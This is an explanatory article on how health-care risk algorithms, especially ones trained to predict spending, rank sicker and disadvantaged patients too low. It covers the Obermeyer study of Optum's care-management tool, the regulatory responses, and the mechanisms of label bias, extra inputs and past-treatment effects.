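# Health AI objectives that quietly penalize high-risk patient subgroups

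## What does it mean for an objective to penalize high-risk patients?

Hospitals and health insurers use algorithms to help decide which patients get extra nursing, which treatments the insurer pays for, and who can buy cover at what price. Each algorithm has an objective, which is the quantity its developers built it to predict, minimize or maximize, such as next year's medical spending, days in hospital or the number of patients who survive. An objective penalizes a group when pursuing it leaves its members with less care, or worse cover, than they would get if the decision followed their medical need. This can happen even when the algorithm is accurate, contains no data on race or genes, and was built by people who intend no harm.

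In an invented but ordinary case, a 58-year-old hotel cleaner has diabetes, high blood pressure and early kidney disease. She has insurance, but the clinic is two buses away, she loses pay for every hour off work, and she rations her insulin towards the end of the month. She sees a doctor twice in the year, and her insurer pays $2,800. A retired man in the same city has the same three diseases, but he has a car and free mornings. He sees a kidney specialist and a diabetes nurse, and his insurer pays $14,000. Their hospital runs a care management program that offers extra nursing, appointments and coordination to patients with complex needs. It fills the places by ranking patients on the spending that an algorithm predicts for the coming year. The retired man gets a place, but the cleaner ranks in the middle of the list and does not, although she is the one going without care. The prediction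 for her may well be correct, because her care will cost little next year too if nothing changes.

Many people are in a position like hers. KFF, a US health policy research organization, reports in *How Does Cost Affect Access to Health Care?* (2026) that 17% of adults delayed or went without care because of cost in 2024, including people who rationed prescription drugs. Narrower questions produce lower figures. In the CDC's *Early Release of Selected Estimates*, based on the US government's 2025 health interview survey, 6.0% had gone without needed medical care because of cost in the past year, and to save money, 7.5% had not taken medication as prescribed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) points out that distance, transport, child care and hourly jobs also keep poor patients away from doctors, even when they have insurance.

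### From a patient's record to a decision

*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) uses "algorithm" for any automated rule that supports a clinical decision, from an age cut-off for cancer screening to an AI model that analyzes medical images. Many tools that allocate care are statistical models between those extremes. They produce a risk score, a number that ranks patients by a predicted outcome.

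Obermeyer and colleagues had inside access to the commercial system they studied, which was built in the usual way. Its inputs were a year of insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications and detailed costs. The developers left race out. For the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, they chose total medical spending in the following year. Training such a model means fitting a rule that predicts the next year's spending from one year's claims, using past patients whose later spending is already on file. The rule then gives each current patient a score.

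A score affects care only once someone attaches a threshold and an action to it. The health system under study automatically put patients above the 97th percentile on the list for the care management program. For those above the 55th percentile, the primary care doctor received background information and a prompt to consider enrollment. Neither step was taken for patients below the 55th percentile.

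Such a score is an estimate, not a measurement of the patient like a blood pressure reading. Paulus and Kent (2020) explain in *Predictably unequal* that nobody can observe one person's risk directly. A model estimates it from how often the outcome occurred among other people with similar recorded features, and choosing different features gives the same person a different estimate. The cleaner's short claims record resembles those of people who cost little, many of whom are healthy, and her score is an average over that group.

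The prediction is also only one step in a longer process. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) trace this process from records of past decisions and outcomes, through a prediction, to a human decision and a new outcome. They argue that developers who judge a system by predictive accuracy alone can end up with one that predicts well but helps nobody, or that harms the people it was meant to serve.

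Most of the trouble for high-risk patients comes from the choice of label. The care management program is meant to find patients in need, but hospital databases don't record need, so the developers use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organizations that buy or build these tools, calls what matters the "ideal target" and what the model predicts the "actual target". For the cleaner, the ideal target is illness that extra help could ease, and the actual target is dollars spent on care. Because sick people run up bills, spending is a sensible proxy unless some groups receive less care than others for the same illness. In that case the label relates to the ideal target differently in different groups, an error called label bias. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues traced the racial bias in the commercial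 system to this error.

"Objective" is a broader term than "label" because some algorithms don't learn from labels. For example, a rule that allocates donor organs to maximize total years of life has an objective and a formula, but may need no training data. Computer scientists often use "proxy" in a different sense, to mean an input that reveals a protected trait, such as a first name that reveals gender. When a decision disadvantages a protected group through such inputs, it is usually called proxy discrimination.

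### Three decisions, and how common the models are

Hospitals and health systems mostly decide who gets extra care, and they routinely use models to do it. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. They found that 59% of hospitals used AI to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care, 70% used it to predict the course or risks of inpatients, and 41% used it to recommend treatments. Hospitals in the most deprived areas were about six percentage points less likely to use predictive AI than otherwise similar hospitals elsewhere. These are percentages of hospitals, so they don't show how many patients the models rank or what label each model predicts. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues cite an older industry estimate that commercial risk-prediction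 tools of the kind they studied are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

Insurers decide which care to pay for, often through prior authorization, which requires their approval before a patient receives treatment. The best count of insurers' AI use comes from state insurance regulators. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that 86 of 93 health insurers (92%) used AI or machine learning, planned to, or were exploring it. That is a high estimate for the industry as a whole, because the survey went mainly to large insurers and the regulators' definition of AI included ordinary regression models. For plans sold to individuals, 52 companies reported AI for approving prior authorization requests and nine reported it for denying them. Doctors' requests are also increasingly machine-written, and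 30% of the hospitals in Richwine and colleagues' survey used generative AI to draft them.

The remaining decision is who is covered and at what price. An insurer can influence it by setting premiums, designing plans that suit some people better than others, or choosing whom to advertise to. Humphreys found no company using an AI model in production to calculate the factors that go into its rates, and most of those interested were still at the research stage. Marketing was further along. In the individual market, 31 companies reported AI for identifying potential customer groups, which shows that the capability exists but is not evidence that any company used it to avoid sick people.

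### Which patients are at high risk

Social risk means circumstances that worsen a person's health or access to care, such as poverty, poor housing or lack of transport. *Meanings and Misunderstandings*, a lexicon for health systems by Hugh Alderwick and Laura Gottlieb, distinguishes social risk factors from social determinants of health. Income is a social determinant that affects everyone's health, for better or worse, whereas a social risk factor is a specific adverse condition like isolation or unstable housing. In the United States these conditions are more common among Black patients and other minorities, which is why much of the evidence on social risk comes from comparisons by race.

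Genetic risk means that inherited variants raise a person's chance of future disease. The US National Cancer Institute notes in its dictionary entry on *genetic predisposition* that a person who has one will not necessarily develop the disease. A woman with a harmful BRCA1 variant, which raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, may be healthy and cost her insurer no more than usual for decades.

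The evidence of harm is stronger for social risk than for genetic risk. Researchers have measured harm through social risk in systems that hospitals were using. Much of the concern about genetic risk is about what an insurer could do with a test result, and about gaps in the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA), which covers health insurance but not life insurance.

Insurers also call people high-risk when an existing illness or disability makes them expensive to cover. The cleaner should count as high-risk on medical grounds, but an insurer looking at her claims would consider her inexpensive to cover.

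Whether ranking high is good or bad for a patient depends on what the ranking is for. Paulus and Kent call a prediction "positively polar" when patients have an interest in a high score, as they do when a hospital rations places in a disease management program or intensive care beds. A prediction is "negatively polar" when a high score leads to something patients don't want, such as involuntary commitment or an investigation after screening for child abuse. When a doctor and a patient are weighing the benefits and harms of a treatment together, both want an accurate prediction, so it has no polarity. By these definitions, a prediction used in insurance is negatively polar if the company may choose or price its customers by expected cost, because customers then want to look healthy. The same BRCA1 result can therefore lead a screening program to offer a woman earlier scans and a life insurer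 to refuse her coverage.

### Underprediction, avoidance and lower valuation

The statement "the algorithm penalizes high-risk patients" can therefore describe quite different faults, and a fix for one may not help another, or may make it worse.

The cleaner's case is an example of underprediction. A model trained on spending ranks her with healthy patients because she misses appointments, even though she is sick, and the hospital acts on that score. The model predicts her spending correctly, but the score is too low as a measure of her need. Training the model on a label closer to need would move her up the list.

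In avoidance, an accurate prediction harms the patient. For example, an insurer correctly predicts that people with hemophilia will cost far more than their premiums bring in, so it leaves the best hemophilia clinic out of its network to make them enroll elsewhere. A better model would only help the insurer identify which patients to avoid. The incentive has to change, and risk adjustment is meant to change it by paying insurers more for members who are expected to cost more.

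An objective can assign less value to treating high-risk patients even when its forecasts are accurate and nobody has a motive to avoid those patients. Suppose a hospital allocates a scarce drug to maximize years of healthy life, and its formula counts a year lived with paralysis as 0.6 of a healthy year. Saving a paralyzed patient then scores lower than saving a healthy patient for the same length of time. Even perfect predictions would not change this ranking, because the disadvantage comes from the weights. Whether such weights are ever defensible is an ethical question that testing accuracy cannot settle.

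### Why the penalty is quiet

Leaving protected traits out of a model gives less protection than it appears to, because other inputs carry much of the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reviews why this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", fails. It also reports experiments on seven standard datasets, two of them medical images, in which the researchers deliberately damaged the training data and tested the models on clean data. Removing members of the disadvantaged group did less harm than conventional wisdom suggests. Corrupting that group's labels was more harmful than removing its members, particularly when other inputs revealed who belonged to the group. Because the corruption was artificial, the experiments can't show how distorted real hospital labels are, but they suggest that developers who check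 only whether every group appears in the data are missing the more harmful problem of corrupted labels.

The model may also pass its own tests. One common test is calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual outcomes at each score. If a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk of some event, about 30% of them should go on to have it, and Chakradeo and colleagues define equal calibration as the requirement that this hold within every group. In symbols, with Y for the label, R for the score and G for the group, a model is calibrated within groups if

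E[Y | R = r, G = g] = r for every score r and every group g.

That equation does not include need. If patients like the cleaner have a predicted cost of $3,000 and go on to cost $3,000, the model is perfectly calibrated for them, however ill they are. *RISED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating such systems before use, states that a model can be calibrated within groups and still under-score the patients with the greatest unmet need. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* says that no automated check will reveal that a model has the wrong target, so a person has to write down the right target and compare the model's target with it.

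*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated at least some of their models for bias, and 57% had evaluated all or most. But a hospital that compared predicted with actual spending in each group could truthfully report that it had checked for bias and still overlook the cleaner.

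Developers had respectable reasons for choosing spending as the label. Claims data record spending well, the programs exist partly to save money, and patients with large future bills might gain the most from help. Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the consequences, call the manufacturer's choice reasonable and note that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had made the same one.

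## How did predicting cost deny extra care to sicker Black patients?

The strongest evidence that training an algorithm to predict spending can keep care from sick people comes from a commercial system that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in a study published in *Science* in October 2019. The study did not name the product, but within days the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which hospitals bought from Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

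The team could check the algorithm's scores against patients' later medical records. It had no contact with the manufacturer until it had finished the analysis.

### Sicker at the same score

The researchers studied every primary care patient at one large academic hospital who was under a risk-based contract between 2013 and 2015. Under these contracts, the hospital bears part of the financial risk if its patients' care costs too much. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65. Many patients appeared in more than one year, so the data covered about 100,000 patient-years.

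The researchers compared each patient's score with the patient's actual costs and sickness in the year the score was meant to predict. They measured sickness mainly by the number of active chronic conditions. They also used blood pressure readings and laboratory results, which show how severe a disease is.

At the 97th percentile of risk, the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same risk score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function, more severe anemia and higher cholesterol. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier diabetes research, the team calculated that this difference implies a 30% difference in mortality from all causes.

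By contrast, the algorithm was well calibrated by race for cost, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, subsequent costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

Both results can be true because Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Because their total cost was lower, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to reach the same predicted cost.

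Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the lower spending comes partly from the barriers that go with poverty and partly from race itself, through discrimination or mistrust. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Their own study does not divide the $1,801 difference in spending between these causes, so it cannot show how much of the penalty was due to poverty.

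Black patients were much sicker on average than White patients, with 1.9 active chronic conditions each against 1.2, but their average score was only slightly higher, not by enough to reflect the difference. An auditor who only counted Black patients near the top of the list would have missed this and might have concluded that the algorithm favored them, because they made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile.

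### How large the gap was

To express the gap as a number of places in the program, the researchers simulated swapping patients across the cut-off. Suppose the White patient who barely qualifies has two chronic conditions, and the Black patient who barely misses has five. The simulation gives the White patient's place to the Black patient, then moves on to the next pair. It stops when the next White patient who would lose a place is as sick as the next Black patient who would gain one.

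At the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients would have held roughly 1,400 of the approximately 3,000 places in the top 3% of 100,000 patient-years, instead of 530.

The 46.5% is the share of places that would have gone to Black patients, not the share of Black patients who would have qualified. The paper's abstract describes these percentages as the percentage "receiving additional help", but the simulation covers only automatic identification, and many patients whom the algorithm identified never enrolled. The swaps also rely on how sick patients turned out to be, which is not available when an algorithm makes its predictions. The 46.5% is therefore best read as a measure of how unequal the ranking was. A working replacement would probably raise Black patients' share of places by less, as the models the team later trained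 did.

### Three labels on the same data

The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the remaining third. The models used the same inputs, which excluded race, and differed only in the label they predicted. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year.

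Each model then selected the 3% of patients with the highest scores. The table shows that group's share of all patients' spending and illness, and the percentage of the group who were Black.

| Label | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
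| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. The patients in that group accounted for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%, about a quarter less. With the model that predicted avoidable cost, the drop was about half as large. Both models selected patients with more chronic illness than the total-cost model did.

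All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer comparing their accuracy would have seen modest differences and could have defended choosing any of the three labels. The racial make-up of the patients scored highest varied far more than the accuracy.

After finishing its analysis, the team contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores.

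The researchers and the company then tried to fix the algorithm by replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, while keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This test on stored data shows that a different label would have ranked patients more fairly, but it does not show that any hospital later enrolled different people.

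### What doctors did with the scores

When the algorithm prompted doctors to consider a patient, they could look at the medical record and see illness that the score had missed. UnitedHealth similarly told the Star Tribune that the program also flags gaps in care, often with social causes, that doctors and health systems can then address.

The enrollment records suggest that doctors corrected very little of the bias. Patients who entered the program made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this group with a simulated selection that ignored race. They kept the number of enrollments in each band of scores the same but drew the patients within each band at random. The simulated group was 18.3% Black. They said doctors had redressed a small part of the bias, but even that may overstate the doctors' effect, since the difference was not statistically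 significant.

Doctors could have enrolled more Black patients without overruling the score. When the simulation took the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each score band, the Black share of enrollment rose to 26.9%. Ignoring the score and enrolling the patients with the most predicted conditions overall raised the share only slightly more, to 29.2%. The doctors' choices were not especially good at finding illness in general, either. The patients they enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, about the same as the random draw, while choosing the sickest patients in each band would have captured 6.4%.

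The comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgment, because enrollment also depended on where a patient was treated, whether the patient lived in a nursing home or had continuous insurance, and human factors that the simulations leave out. Some patients may have turned down a place that a doctor offered.

### Was cost a reasonable target?

UnitedHealth's main defense was that the researchers had confirmed the model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The calibration results show that this is correct, and hospitals with risk-based contracts have good reason to care about cost. The field also usually judged such algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, did so when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one.

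The problem with this defense is that care management does not reduce every kind of spending. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, it works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home, so the savings have to come from avoidable costs. Avoidable cost was a better label than total cost for finding patients with high avoidable costs. The model trained on it captured 21.5% of those costs, while the model trained on total cost captured 18.7%. The chronic-conditions model, which was not trained on cost, captured only slightly less, at 18.2%.

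A hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore have had reason to switch from predicting total cost to predicting avoidable cost, and the switch would have raised the Black share of its top group from 14.1% to 21.0%. Patients with high avoidable costs are not necessarily the ones whose crises a nurse could prevent, but that objection applies at least as strongly to total cost.

Obermeyer (2024) objected in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony for the US Senate Finance Committee, that many developers still sold cost predictors as tools that predict "health risks" or "health needs". A hospital told that a tool measures need has no reason to ask whether it wants to rank patients by spending, a decision it could make if it knew the tool forecasts spending.

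### Limits of the study and later tests

The study covered one hospital, and its main comparison was between two racial groups. The manufacturer's replication largely resolves the concern about the single site, at least for people with commercial insurance. The comparison by race supports general claims about social risk less than it may seem to. In the same testimony, Obermeyer said that poorer, rural and less-educated patients are disadvantaged in the same way, because they too get less care than they need. The mechanism makes that likely, but the study did not measure it.

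The count of chronic conditions has a more serious limitation because it includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. Patients who rarely see a doctor have undiagnosed illness, so the count probably understates how sick Black patients were, and the true gap may be larger than 4.8 conditions against 3.8. The blood tests help measure undiagnosed illness, but only in patients who had them.

The program itself may also have affected the data. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalyzed the team's released data and found that, as a proxy for health, cost had different error rates for enrolled and unenrolled patients. One explanation is that enrolled patients receive more care, which makes their bills larger for the same illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues had run checks that ruled out a large effect of the program on their health measures.

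The study also did not follow the patients who missed out to see whether their health suffered. It documents unequal access to a program that health systems widely consider effective, and the medical harm is inferred from that.

There is little other evidence on algorithms of this kind. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a systematic review for the US government, screened 11,500 citations and found 17 studies of how health care algorithms affect racial disparities. Only this study dealt with high-risk care management. The review rated its risk of bias as moderate. None of the 17 studies was rated as having a lower risk, and five were rated as having a higher one.

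According to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, called it "truly inconceivable" that other companies' algorithms did not have the same problem. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, then reported that two cost-predicting models sold by their employer, the rival actuarial firm Milliman, did not. They tested the models on Medicare claims, comparing 135,247 Black patients with the same number of White patients of similar ages. Among the 3% with the highest scores, Black patients had 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients 21.7 under one model, and both groups had 22.1 under the other.

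Milliman had a commercial interest in this result, and the test had an important weakness that the original did not. Rode and Leida had no laboratory results, so they counted conditions from insurance claims, the same kind of record the models used as input. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, it would be missing from both the scores and the check, as Rode and Leida acknowledge. They also counted a much broader range of conditions, averaging more than nine per person, and Medicare patients differ from the mostly younger, commercially insured patients at the hospital.

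Even so, the result may be partly real. Milliman's models predict cost without using a patient's past costs as an input, and they make little use of past procedures. Rode and Leida suggest that this keeps low past spending from lowering the scores of people who had trouble getting care.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict future cost, using the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used all the available information, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only current health. At every program size, the health-only model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also enrolled more Black patients. Because the health-only model left out both past costs and demographics,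 the comparison does not show which omission mattered more. But it does show that a developer who has to keep a cost label can still reduce the damage by choosing the inputs carefully.

Changing the label is still the more direct fix. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a 2025 study, compared the same three labels using a metric based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. Black and White patients in the high-risk group differed significantly when total or avoidable cost defined that group, but the difference disappeared when chronic conditions defined it.

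### What the company and regulators did

New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on October 25, 2019, the day *Science* published the study. According to the Star Tribune, they told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. Neither department appears to have published a finding since.

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, and five of the largest health care companies. *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Senator Wyden's office, lists the companies as UnitedHealth, Blue Cross Blue Shield, Cigna, Humana and Aetna. The senators wanted to know which algorithms the companies used and what safeguards they had against bias. Eight of the top US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society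 of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

Optum cooperated with the researchers, who wrote in 2019 that they hoped to put the improvements into a future version of the algorithm. The researchers also offered other organizations free help removing bias, according to *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary from NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. There appears to be no public evidence of whether Optum changed the label in the product it sells, or whether more Black patients entered care management programs as a result.

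In the most recent public account of the wider market, Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee in February 2024 that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". At the same hearing, Wyden named Optum's tool and said it spread because "there was nobody watching" (*Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care*, 2024). He added that the federal health department did not yet oversee the technology that insurers and health systems use to decide on care.

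New York's financial regulator addressed the subject again in July 2024, in guidance for the insurers it supervises. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that insurers must assess AI systems for unfair discrimination before using them, look for a less biased alternative if one group fares disproportionately badly, and take responsibility for tools they buy from others. The guidance covers underwriting and pricing, so it does not address how hospitals rank patients for extra care.

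## Why can an accurate model rank needy patients too low?

Label bias made the commercial algorithm rank Black patients too low even though it predicted their costs well. Accurate models also misrank patients because past treatment changed the outcomes they learn from, some patients have few or no records, and earlier decisions affect later data. Researchers have measured label bias and sparse records in real patients. They have documented cases of the effect of past treatment but have few estimates of its size. Most work on feedback from earlier decisions is mathematical.

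### Label bias in round numbers

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 patients have identical needs, scored from 3 to 6. Each point of need leads to $2,000 of spending a year in group A but only $1,500 in group B, whose members get less care for the same illness. A hospital offers extra care to everyone whose predicted spending is at least $8,000 a year, and its model predicts spending perfectly.

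| Need level | People in each group | Spending per person, A | Spending per person, B | Admitted from A | Admitted from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | $6,000 | $4,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | $8,000 | $6,000 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | $10,000 | $7,500 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | $12,000 | $9,000 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 100 | | | 60 | 10 |

If the hospital filled the same 70 places by need, it would take all 60 people at levels 5 and 6. The last ten places would go to people at level 4, about five from each group, so each group would get about 35 places. Under the cost ranking, the hospital instead admits 30 people from A at level 4 and leaves out 20 people from B at level 5.

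If each unit of need produces k dollars of spending, a cut-off of c dollars is equivalent to a cut-off of c/k units of need. That is 8,000/2,000 = 4 units for group A and 8,000/1,500 = 5.33 units for group B. A better cost model can't narrow this gap, because the predictions already match actual spending exactly in both groups.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, turn this into a formal definition. Take the best possible prediction of the proxy for each group, and call it the score. The proxy is biased if people with the same score differ in the true outcome depending on their group:

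E[need | score = s, group A] ≠ E[need | score = s, group B]

At a score of $6,000, for example, patients in A have a need of 3 and patients in B have a need of 4. A developer cannot detect this difference from cost data alone and needs at least one other measure of need that is not biased in the same way.

Scarcity makes the disparity worse. With a cut-off of $6,000, the hospital would admit 100 people from A and 60 from B. At $10,000 it would admit 30 from A and nobody from B. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, derive a general relationship in which the relative disparity D between two groups grows as

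D ∝ exp(t · ρ · Δ)

where t is the cut-off, which rises as places become scarcer, ρ is how accurately the model ranks people, and Δ is the underlying gap between the groups. Because the three terms multiply, a more accurate ranking widens the disparity most when there are few places. They tested the formula in simulations and on data from Canadian child welfare and US cancer care, and they conclude that debiasing alone cannot remove the problem. That conclusion matters most where groups really differ in what the program is meant to rank. In the example above the groups differ only in spending, so ranking by need would close the gap.

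### Why more data can make the ranking worse

Now suppose the model can infer each patient's need level from diagnoses but has no information that distinguishes the two groups. Its best prediction is the average of the two rates, $1,750 per unit of need. The $8,000 cut-off then admits everyone at levels 5 and 6, 30 people from each group.

This model forecasts spending less accurately. Its predictions are off by $250 per unit of need, too low for A and too high for B, which comes to $1,000 for the average patient. If the two groups live in different areas, a developer can make the predictions perfect again by adding postcode to the inputs. That would improve the model's score on every standard accuracy test, but the hospital would go back to admitting 60 people from A and 10 from B.

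Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out when this happens. Let C be the cost that the model is trained to predict and N the need that matters, on the same scale. A smaller model predicts cost from inputs X, and a larger model adds an input Z. If each model is judged by its mean squared error as a prediction of need, then

error of larger model − error of smaller model = {E[Var(C | X)] − E[Var(C | X, Z)]} − 2 E[Cov(E[C | X, Z], N | X)]

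The part in curly brackets is how much Z improves the prediction of cost, and it is never negative. The larger model can therefore predict need better only if the covariance in the last term is positive and large enough. This means that among patients with the same X, those the larger model scores higher must also tend to have greater need. If they don't, any change Z makes to the predictions makes them less accurate for need.

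A simpler rule applies to a single input that enters the model linearly. The developer should leave it out if, among patients with the same X, it is correlated with cost but not with need, or correlated with cost and need in opposite directions. The postcode meets the first condition, because it adds no information about need once the diagnoses are known.

Opposite correlations can arise when past records are among the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give an example from policing. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer offenses but is more likely to be arrested again. The same can happen with past spending. If a patient from A and a patient from B both spent $6,000 last year, the patient from B is probably sicker, but the patient from A may well spend more next year.

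More inputs generally help if the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise. Postcode could also carry real information about need, for instance if damp housing makes people sicker than their diagnoses suggest. In the policing simulations, the smaller model performed better only when neighborhood was weakly enough related to actual offending. Nobody records need directly, so a developer usually has to judge the direction of its correlation with postcode from what they know about how the data were produced.

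Two tests on care management data support the theory. In the comparison described earlier, removing the 22 inputs on past costs and demographics helped a cost model find more high-need patients. Mhasawade and colleagues used the same synthetic dataset to test adding race. Without race, their model overpredicted costs for Black patients relative to White patients, which an auditor might reasonably report as a fault. Adding race made the two groups' costs equal at the 55th percentile, the cut-off for a doctor's review, but widened the gap in chronic conditions between Black and White patients with the same score. Both tests used synthetic records that imitate those of one hospital, so they show how the extra inputs change a realistic ranking, but they didn't affect which real patients got a place.

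### When past treatment hides a patient's risk

A hospital deciding who needs extra help wants to know what would happen to each patient without it, but its records show what happened after doctors had chosen whom to treat. Decision dependency is this effect of past treatment decisions on the outcomes a model learns from.

The standard notation gives every patient two possible outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. Suppose the outcome is an emergency admission. If T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, the recorded outcome is

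Y = Y(0) − T × [Y(0) − Y(1)]

Averaging over patients with the same features X gives

E[Y | X] = E[Y(0) | X] − p(X) × b(X)

where p(X) is the share of those patients who received the treatment, and b(X) is the average amount by which it lowered their risk. Ordinary training estimates E[Y | X], although the decision depends on E[Y(0) | X]. The prediction is too low by p(X) × b(X), so the error is largest for patients whom doctors often treated and who benefited a lot.

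Suppose 30% of patients with severe heart failure would have an emergency admission without regular nursing visits, and 10% would with them. If 90% of these patients received visits in the past, their recorded rate is 30% − 0.9 × 20% = 12%. Another group has a 20% risk and never received visits, so its recorded rate is 20%. An accurate model of the records ranks the heart failure patients lower, and a hospital that acted on this ranking would stop the visits that lowered their risk.

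In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), Coston, Mishler and colleagues made this argument about tools that screen calls to child welfare hotlines. They warned that standard models underestimate the risk of cases in which past intervention worked, and that standard tests do not show the error because they use the same records.

The best-known medical example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the model gave low risks to patients with asthma because such patients had often received effective intensive care in hospital. Sending them home would have deprived them of the care that had lowered their risk. QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to offer statins, has a milder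 version of the problem, according to the same paper. Its developers ignored statins that patients started during the study period, so a person can appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug.

The formula also suggests that the problem is likely to be more serious for common treatments, such as statins or hospital admission, than for rare ones. Only 1.3% of the patients whom Obermeyer and colleagues studied were in the care management program, so p(X) was tiny for most types of patient and the program could have distorted their average outcomes only slightly.

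When cost is the label, the error can run in the opposite direction. Extra care may add to a patient's bills, which makes b(X) negative and the patient's score too high. In the reanalysis of the hospital's released data, *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* reports that, among patients with high need, cost failed to flag 39% of those not enrolled but only 13% of those enrolled. Among patients without high need, it wrongly flagged 37% of those not enrolled and 64% of those enrolled. The paper's experiments on other data show that correcting for only the poor label or only the treatment effect leaves a model unreliable.

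A correction for decision dependency is possible under three assumptions, which Zhang and Coston (2026) set out in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, a study of whether language models notice the problem. Consistency means that an untreated patient's recorded outcome is that patient's Y(0), and the usual version also requires that treating one patient does not change another's outcome. Under ignorability, among patients with the same X, who got treated had nothing to do with how they would have fared untreated. Overlap requires that every type of patient had some chance of going untreated. It then follows that

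E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first equality follows from ignorability and the second from consistency, while overlap ensures that there are untreated patients to learn from. A developer can therefore train the model on untreated patients only. Alternatively, the developer can give treated patients a weight of zero and each untreated patient a weight of 1/Pr(T = 0 | X), so that untreated patients of a type doctors usually treated count for more. The weighted average of the outcomes is again E[Y(0) | X].

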